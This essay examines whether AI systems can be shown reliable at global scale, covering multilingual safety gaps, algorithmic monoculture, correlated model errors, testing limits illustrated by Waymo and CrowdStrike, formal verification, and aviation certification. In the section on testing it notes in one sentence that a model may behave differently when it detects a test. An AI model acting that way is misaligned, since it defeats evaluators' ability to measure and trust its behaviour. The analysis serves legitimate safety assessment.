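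The languages differ too. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, and Oppong and colleagues found much of the English signal only in Swahili, and in just one model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to have largely closed the gap for refusing harmful requests in widely spoken languages. These studies provide almost no evidence about how the companies' models behave in Twi or Khmer, or on subtler tasks such as correcting a user's false belief about a medicine.

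### The claimed "alignment trilemma"

Even mastering every language would not settle whose values a system should follow. Sahoo and colleagues imagine an answer that raters in San Francisco find helpful because it is direct, but raters in Tokyo find harmful because it is impolite. They claim that no system trained with RLHF can represent diverse values, be trained with a feasible amount of computation, and be robust to attacks and changed conditions. They argue that achieving both representation and robustness takes a number of operations that grows like 2ᵈ, where d is the number of features describing the context. They also say that representing the whole world takes 10 million to 100 million samples, while developers collect 10,000 or fewer.

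Their definition of representation is much easier to satisfy than this suggests. A policy π, meaning a way for the model to behave, is ε-representative if

|average of V(π) over all people − the developer's estimate of that average| ≤ ε

where V(π) is how much a given person values the policy. For one fixed policy, this is an ordinary polling problem. Suppose each person's value lies between 0 and 1, and the developer asks n people chosen at random from the whole world. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,500 people. Neither the size of the population nor the number of cultures appears in the formula. What matters is that the sample is random, and ten million raters from one country could still give the wrong answer.

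Training is harder than polling because it involves choosing among many policies. About 88,000 randomly chosen raters would be enough to estimate the average scores of a million policies at once, but each rater would have to score every policy. In practice, a model has to predict most of the scores, and it may predict badly for people unlike the raters. This difficulty does not by itself make the required resources grow exponentially.

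Human norms are related across contexts, so a model can apply what it learns in one context to others. People who value politeness towards a doctor, for example, usually value it towards a teacher too. If the right answer in each context were unrelated to the right answer in every other, raters would have to settle each context separately, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of features that define them. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ contexts. Prach and Lampert's robust classifier had the same problem when it had to learn an arbitrary rule.

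The claim about robustness has a similar weakness. The formal definition covers randomly drawn changes in conditions and allows the system to fail in a small share of them. But the argument for intractability uses a much stricter standard, requiring the best policy against the worst change an attacker could find.

The definition also does not match what most people mean by representation. It tests only whether the developer's estimate is accurate, so a model that everyone hates counts as perfectly representative if the developer knows this. An average can also hide how poorly a model serves a minority. If 90% of people value a model at 0.9 and the other 10% value it at 0.1, the average is 0.82. A model that everyone values at 0.8 has a lower average but serves the minority far better.

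A developer who cared about minorities would need to estimate each group separately. The same method needs about 45,000 raters per country, or 9 million in total, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.01 in all 200 countries at once. That total is close to the lower end of the range that Sahoo and colleagues give. Allowing an error of 0.05 reduces it to about 360,000. Representing many groups is expensive, but the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, so the conflict is economic rather than logical, at least for measuring values.

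One system also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It could be direct in San Francisco and more polite in Tokyo. Some of the safety judges that Abdullahi and colleagues tested can read a new policy each time they run, so different regions could write their own rules without retraining the model. This works less well when people within a region disagree. A national rule about discussing religion may suit the majority and silence a minority. Adding more raters would reveal that conflict but wouldn't resolve it.

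### Who uses AI

A system can work well in a language and still reach few of its speakers. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% and 13.1% in the first half. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, although people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use generative AI.

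Microsoft bases these estimates on telemetry, the usage data that its products send back, and adjusts them for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimates are probably less certain in countries where most people go online by phone and few use Windows, because they depend more on the adjustments there. The figures measure use, not the quality of the answers or the reasons other people don't use AI. Those reasons matter because better Hausa translation, for example, would not help someone who has no internet connection.

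Price can affect the quality of the AI people have access to. A clinic that can't afford a leading closed model could download a small open one and run it on its own computers. But Llama 3.1-8B, one such model, had the largest safety gap between languages of the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

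## What happens when everyone relies on the same few systems

If one system did reach everyone, even its rare errors would happen every day. Suppose a billion people each make ten requests a day, and the system makes one serious error per million requests. That is 10,000 serious errors a day, or about 3.7 million a year. With only 1,000 users, the same system would make one serious error about every 100 days, and its developer might think it was flawless.

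Spreading the requests over a thousand systems with the same error rate would change how failures cluster, but not their total number. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. With a thousand systems of equal size, about one breaks down each day, and its million users can switch to another. A single system serving all billion people would break down only once in almost three years on average, but they would all lose it at once.

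### When safeguards fail together

Developers often add safeguards to catch a system's errors. Suppose the medical question-answering system has a filter that blocks dangerous advice and a second model that reviews whatever gets through. If each safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, perhaps because both learned from the same outdated drug guideline. That cause makes both fail together once in 10,000 uses. Their separate failures coincide less than once in a million uses, which adds almost nothing to the total. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as in the first calculation. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is why backup parts in aircraft and layers of protection in reactors need to fail for different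 reasons. A third safeguard that relied on the same guideline would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all three fail once in 10,000 uses.

An outage in ordinary software shows what can happen when many organizations rely on the same system. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was much greater than that share suggests, because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers crashed at the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff had to keep records on paper.

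CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a file that defined 21 input fields for a new kind of threat detection and software that supplied only 20. When an update used the 21st field for the first time, the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Several checks had missed the mismatch because none of them made the software read the 21st field. The 12 automated test cases and the first updates sent to customers all allowed any value in that field, so the software didn't need to check it. The program that validated each update assumed that the software would supply all 21 fields.

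CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these precautions did not cover the smaller, more frequent updates that describe new threats. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since started releasing these updates in stages too.

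The faulty file was not part of CrowdStrike's AI, but AI developers also send updates to many users at once. A crash is obvious, but if an update made a chatbot's medical advice slightly worse, the chatbot would still appear to work, and noticing the problem could take much longer than 78 minutes.

### A more accurate algorithm that leaves its users worse off

Sharing a system can do harm even when the system works properly. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a model in which two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own reviewer's ranking or a more accurate one from an algorithm available to both firms.

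Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking puts them in that order, and a bad ranking moves the best candidate to last place. Each firm's reviewer independently produces a good ranking 80% of the time, and the algorithm does so 90% of the time. The candidate worth 1 always gets a job. The best candidate gets one unless every ranking is bad, which happens 4% of the time with two reviewers and 10% of the time with one shared algorithm. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire.

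| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its reviewer | 5.85 | 4.95 |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if it had never existed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, then for reviewers of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors don't meet these conditions, and in one of them sharing makes no difference. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also removes the problem.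 In the example, an algorithm that was right 97% of the time would give the two firms 10.7 in total, compared with 10.6 from their own reviewers.

The losses from sharing a system can be small. In one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, sharing reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, it reduced the average value from 0.552 to 0.551. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire produces, sharing can turn the total value from positive to negative.

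*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that if no candidate has a negative value and no firm can gain by switching to a different ranking, the total value of the hires is at least half the best possible total, for any number of firms and algorithms. In the actual arrangement, earlier firms have already taken some of the people hired in the best arrangement, and the rest would still be available. If those already taken account for at least half the best total, the actual hires are worth at least that much. If not, the values that firms would each expect from switching to their rankings in the best arrangement add up to more than half the best total. Since no firm can gain by switching, the actual hires must be worth at least as much as that sum.

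They consider this reassuring, but a guarantee that allows half the value to be lost is fairly weak. The guarantee also assumes that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A shared algorithm that consistently underrates good candidates from one group breaks this assumption, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

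Buying models from different developers helps firms avoid monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to two large sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
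|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This agreement makes one model less useful for checking another. When two models both get a Helm question wrong, their answers differ only 40% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

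In the same study, 20 models also scored real résumés. In a simulation, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have missed out (0.75²⁰), and if all the firms had used one model, 75% would have. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere in the simulation may have been unsuited to the job. The newest models in the study date from late 2024, so current ones may agree more or less often.

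A high correlation can also come from how researchers measure errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered roughly 50% to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from completely different sources.

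Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise the broader objection that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4%. But suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting each hard question right. Both will then be wrong on 8% of all questions, although neither model's error on any one question makes the other's more likely. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in the data Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected.

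However, this adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. Researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from other developers, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

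The 8% matters to anyone who relies on two models as safeguards, whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A model with different training might help if the two share a blind spot, while a better model or a human expert may be needed if the questions are simply hard.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* when developers can train several models on the same data without giving them the same blind spots. Training usually involves some random choices, and if an error depends on those choices, training again can fix it. For example, if each run independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, five runs will all do so only 0.03% of the time. But if the data contain nobody like that applicant, more runs won't reliably help, and only more data can fix the error. A group that makes up one person in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent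 from a random sample of 1,000 people, and a 0.7% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. People whose languages have little text on the web may face a similar problem, since asking a second or third chatbot may just produce another poor answer.

### The case for sharing

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) warns that shared systems could shut the same people out everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) replies that when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a system doesn't change how many people go without one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Separate algorithms can also leave out someone whom every firm ranks second. Raghavan is familiar with the problem, having co-written the 2021 result.

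This argument works well for jobs but less well for things that are not in fixed supply, such as loans. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who could repay a loan. If their errors are independent, all five refuse only one such person in 100,000, compared with one in ten if they share a model. But independent errors also let more people who can't repay get loans. If each bank wrongly accepts 10% of these people, 41% of them will find a lender when the errors are independent, compared with 10% when the banks share a model. Medical advice is not in fixed supply either, and a patient who asks several independent sources is more likely to hear the right answer but also more likely to hear a wrong one.

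When firms share a model, this can also reduce the advantage of people who have time to send many applications. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

A shared system can also combine many estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best candidates, followed closely by firms using their own estimates. An ordinary shared algorithm, with one estimate per candidate, did worst. But someone has to pay for the separate estimates before an algorithm can average them, and firms may stop producing their own once a cheap shared system exists.

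Hedden and Raghavan think the most serious objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out that the platform was wrong. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups identified the better option more often, because an unlucky start in one group did not affect the others. A shared algorithm could deliberately try uncertain options, but few customers want to accept a choice that is probably worse today so that other people get better ones later.

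Sharing a system also lets developers find and repair a fault once for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias is easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when they result from many algorithms interacting. With a thousand separate hiring tools, each owner would have to find the problem separately.

A central repair achieves less the more damage a fault has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, which protected every computer that had not yet received it. But the computers that had already crashed had to be repaired separately, and ten days passed before the company reported that about 99% of them were back online. An AI developer can correct a model on its own servers for all users at once, but the correction won't change copies that people have downloaded or help patients who have already followed the wrong advice.

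## How far tests and proofs can establish reliability

Before releasing a medical system to a billion people, a developer would want evidence that it makes at most one serious error per million requests. A short test without errors can't provide this, because a system that fails rarely, but still too often, will pass most short tests. The statistical rule of three says that after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

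To derive the rule, let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that the system passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate still has a chance of producing a clean record, but it is less than 5%.

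By this rule, 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes 3 million. If a doctor needed one minute to check each answer, checking 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Even then, the result would apply only to all languages combined. Showing the same for each of thirty languages would take thirty times as many answers.

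A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A developer who sees one failure in 300 trials can therefore claim only a failure rate below 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the developer can't count the other 299 trials as clean trials of the repaired version, because they tested the old version and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The trials must also resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of three questions provide little more evidence than three trials, and a model's results on exam questions in English are a poor predictor of how well it will answer worried parents writing in Swahili. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

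### One failure in a billion hours

If a system runs continuously and fails at a steady rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Confirming aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, with 95% confidence would therefore take three billion hours without such a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the software would need 342,000 years to complete those hours, and ten thousand copies would need 34 years.

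In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to avoid billions of hours of testing. One idea was to have separate teams each write their own version of a program, then run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testers can confirm the first figure with 300,000 clean hours. But the second figure holds only if the failures are independent, and programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. To confirm that the versions almost never fail together, testers would still have to run them together for billions of hours.

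Engineers can also estimate future reliability by extrapolating from the improvement they see as they fix faults. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), pointed out that fixing faults has diminishing returns. A fault that causes a failure every 100 hours shows up quickly and is well worth fixing, but one that causes a failure every million hours takes about that long to appear, and fixing it hardly changes the failure rate.

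They also calculated how confident someone can be in a system if they know only that it has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, a system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. An assessor who is much more confident than this must be relying on something besides the tests, such as a very simple design or a long record with similar products. That may be reasonable, and safety arguments combine such evidence with test results.

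Faster computers help only partly. A simulator can run a million hours of driving overnight, but only in situations its designers thought to include.

Test results also become weaker evidence when the system or its use changes. If a steel beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can assume that it will hold nine. Engineers can't make similar assumptions about software. A CrowdStrike update, for example, crashed computers when it used a 21st input field for the first time. Retraining a language model can alter every parameter, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained to sound warmer got worse at medical questions while their scores on most standard tests stayed about the same. Strictly, a clean record applies only to the version and conditions that produced it. Developers usually assume that some of it still applies after a small change, but they have to judge how much.

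### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of these limits, because researchers can count miles and crashes and compare them with human driving. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to them in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before developers sold them.

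Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that distance, though mostly while serving the public. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the 95% intervals were calculated from those counts on the assumption that the human figures are exact.

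| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds from police records of crashes on non-freeway streets. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to police, but it makes no such correction for the other two outcomes. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful, sober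 driver.

Some of the advantage could come from the vehicle. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average 12-year-old car on American roads. This probably explains only a little of the advantage, because in an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

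An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), gives similar results. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Self-driving companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

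The judgments were subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the self-driving cars. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, but about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. These results don't apply to Waymo's competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles.

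### What the miles can't yet show

Deaths are rare, and Waymo says it still has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. It groups them with serious injuries. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the 2016 figure partly because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways, which are safer per mile.

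Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record. By the rule of three, we can conclude from this record with 95% confidence only that Waymo's fatal crash rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the human rate.

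Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a later fatal crash, in September 2025. As a Waymo turned off the road to park, a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in only one, its rate would be below 1.7 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, which is lower than the human rate. With two, the upper limit would be 2.3, which is higher than the human rate. A single crash, even one that another driver caused, can therefore determine whether we can conclude that Waymo's rate is lower.

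Results for individual cities can mislead for the same reason. Waymo's figures show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles driven there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The total also combines miles from every version of the software since the service began. Waymo says that splitting them up would leave too few for comparison, and it reviews each new release separately before using it. The cities in the comparison get almost no snow, but in July 2026 Waymo announced plans to drive without a specialist on board in Denver, where snow is common, and to add a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The old miles are still some evidence about driving in snow, since many of the skills are the same, but they include no icy roads.

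A car can also leave its tested conditions by mistake. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, a car pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. According to Understanding AI, this was one of 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, someone hit a Waymo from behind. The mistakes Waymo may have made mostly involved being too cautious, such as stopping in the wrong place.

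Crash rates per mile are also weak evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet. In April 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The company had reported over 118 million driverless miles. A fault in shared software can stop every car at once, so those miles can't be treated as millions of independent trials for such a fault.

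### A theorem about accuracy, trust and reasoning

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would think of, so it might succeed where testing can't. But mathematics has limits of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in reasoning at once. Their definitions are strict:

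- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human can prove the answer.

The proof uses a question about computer programs. Let A be a system that reads a program and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A itself always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Now write a program G that consults A about G:

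```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always stops":
        run forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answers "always stops", G runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers "doesn't always stop", G stops and A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", in which case G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, so a human can solve a problem that A can't. A more elaborate program extends the result to systems that give random answers or sometimes never finish. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because someone can then write a new G that calls the retrained system.

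The theorem is correct, but it implies less about real systems than its title suggests. The same argument applies to people. Suppose G asks Alice instead of A. Alice can't correctly answer that G stops, but Bob can prove that it does if he assumes that Alice is never wrong, so by this definition Alice isn't human-level either. The argument shows that no reasoner can correctly answer every question about its own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior.

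The theorem does not apply to a system that rarely errs. Such a system can answer "always stops" for G, be wrong about that one program, and be right about a billion others. It would not count as accurate in the paper's sense, but few people would refuse to use it for that reason. When a patient asks about a rash, the correct answer does not depend on what the system replies. Self-reference could arise in software work, such as when a coding agent has to check a program that calls the same agent, but developers could send such cases to a different checker.

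Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, but a system that is calibrated in the ordinary sense and seldom wrong can still answer. Ordinary calibration concerns many cases together, while their version requires the probability to be within 0.25 of the truth for every program on which the system doesn't abstain. A program with no random steps either stops or runs forever, so giving it an 80% chance of stopping violates the requirement if it runs forever, even if the system is well calibrated overall. Under this requirement, any system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

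The result also applies to computations with a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program that a person who trusts the system can quickly prove will not stop within T steps, while an accurate system needs almost T steps to reach the same answer. If T is large enough, no computer could finish in practice. But this program also consults the system about itself, so the same escape applies.

### What a proof can cover

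Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that it can't guarantee the safety of a general AI system. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. He adds that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

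These theorems concern a single method that must work for every program. Engineers only need to prove properties of the program they have built, and they can keep that program simple enough for the proof to succeed. They can also reject any change that comes without a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, although it may take impractically long. He regards restrictions on change as a sacrifice of generality, but the sacrifice is small for a medical system, which does not need to rewrite itself without review.

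Suppose the medical system recommends a dose d, and a small separate program limits it. The program looks up the maximum safe dose per kilogram, m, multiplies it by the patient's weight, w, and returns the smaller of d and mw. If d is at most mw, the output is d, which is within the limit. Otherwise, the output is mw, which is the limit. These two cases cover every number the AI model could produce, including one that an attacker has manipulated, and the proof holds however often the developer retrains the model.

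The proof doesn't show that the drug is right for the patient. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the program will allow more than twice the safe dose, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also assumes that the computer runs the program correctly.

Engineers have verified much larger components. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI models can now do much of this kind of work, and nobody has to trust them, because a small program can check each step of a proof, whoever wrote it.

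Neural networks are harder to verify. Many are built from units that are either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) found a way to rule out most combinations without checking them. They proved several properties of networks this size designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, including one about the network's advice when another aircraft is distant and much slower. Large language models are harder still to verify, partly because they have billions of parameters.

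A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for good medical advice. A developer might want to prove that a system never tells a patient to stay at home when doctors would agree on emergency care, but no formula identifies every message that describes an emergency. The developer could prove something simpler, for example that any message containing "chest pain" gets a reply with an ambulance number. That guarantee would not cover a patient who writes that "an elephant is sitting on my chest", and the system would also send the number to someone who writes "no chest pain". A longer list of phrases would catch more emergencies, but someone would still have to test it on real messages to learn how many it misses.

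## How aviation became safe and what it took

The rule of three implies that no affordable test programme could have shown in advance that airliners would be as safe as they are. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure airline safety in deaths per passenger boarding, the chance that a passenger will die on a flight. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News, 2024) gives their worldwide figures.

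| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. These figures include deliberate attacks, but not the roughly 4,760 deaths from Covid-19 that the researchers link to infections on planes.

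Airlines also carried far more people. About 5 billion passengers flew in 2025, according to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, and 387 people died, or about one per 13 million passengers. At the 1968–1977 rate, about 14,000 would have died. Capability, reach and reliability therefore rose together, but reach grew over decades, so far fewer people flew in the most dangerous years. Deaths vary a lot from year to year. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

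Air safety still varies greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In the first two, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, about one passenger boarding in 80 million ended in death in 2018–2022. In the third group, which contains all other countries, the risk was 36.5 times that of the first group, or about one in 2.2 million. That is slightly worse than the world average in 1998–2007. The higher-risk countries have improved too, though later, and are now safer than the leading countries were a few decades ago, according to an MIT News report on an earlier study by Barnett.

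Differences in aircraft explain only part of this. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 9.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines over the past five years and 0.18 for North Asian airlines. For jets alone, the rates were 5.37 and 0.14, still a 38-fold difference. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), however, attributes all of Africa's fatality risk in those years to propeller aircraft. But African airlines make only about half a million jet flights a year, so five years without a death on a jet is weak evidence that their jets are as safe as other airlines'.

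All these countries have signed up to the same international standards, but not all can enforce them. National regulators' average score in ICAO's audits was 69% in 2025, and they scored lowest on fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

### How regulators certify an airliner

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes its accepted method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers list everything an aircraft's systems do and work out what would happen if each function failed. The more severe the result, the less often they may allow it to happen.

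| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of one per billion hours.

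The target applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. If the average flight lasts two hours, the 38 million flights in 2025 took about 76 million hours. Over that time, a fleet that only just met the combined limit would have had about eight catastrophic accidents from system failures alone. ICAO counted four fatal accidents from all causes, so airliners do better than the combined limit requires.

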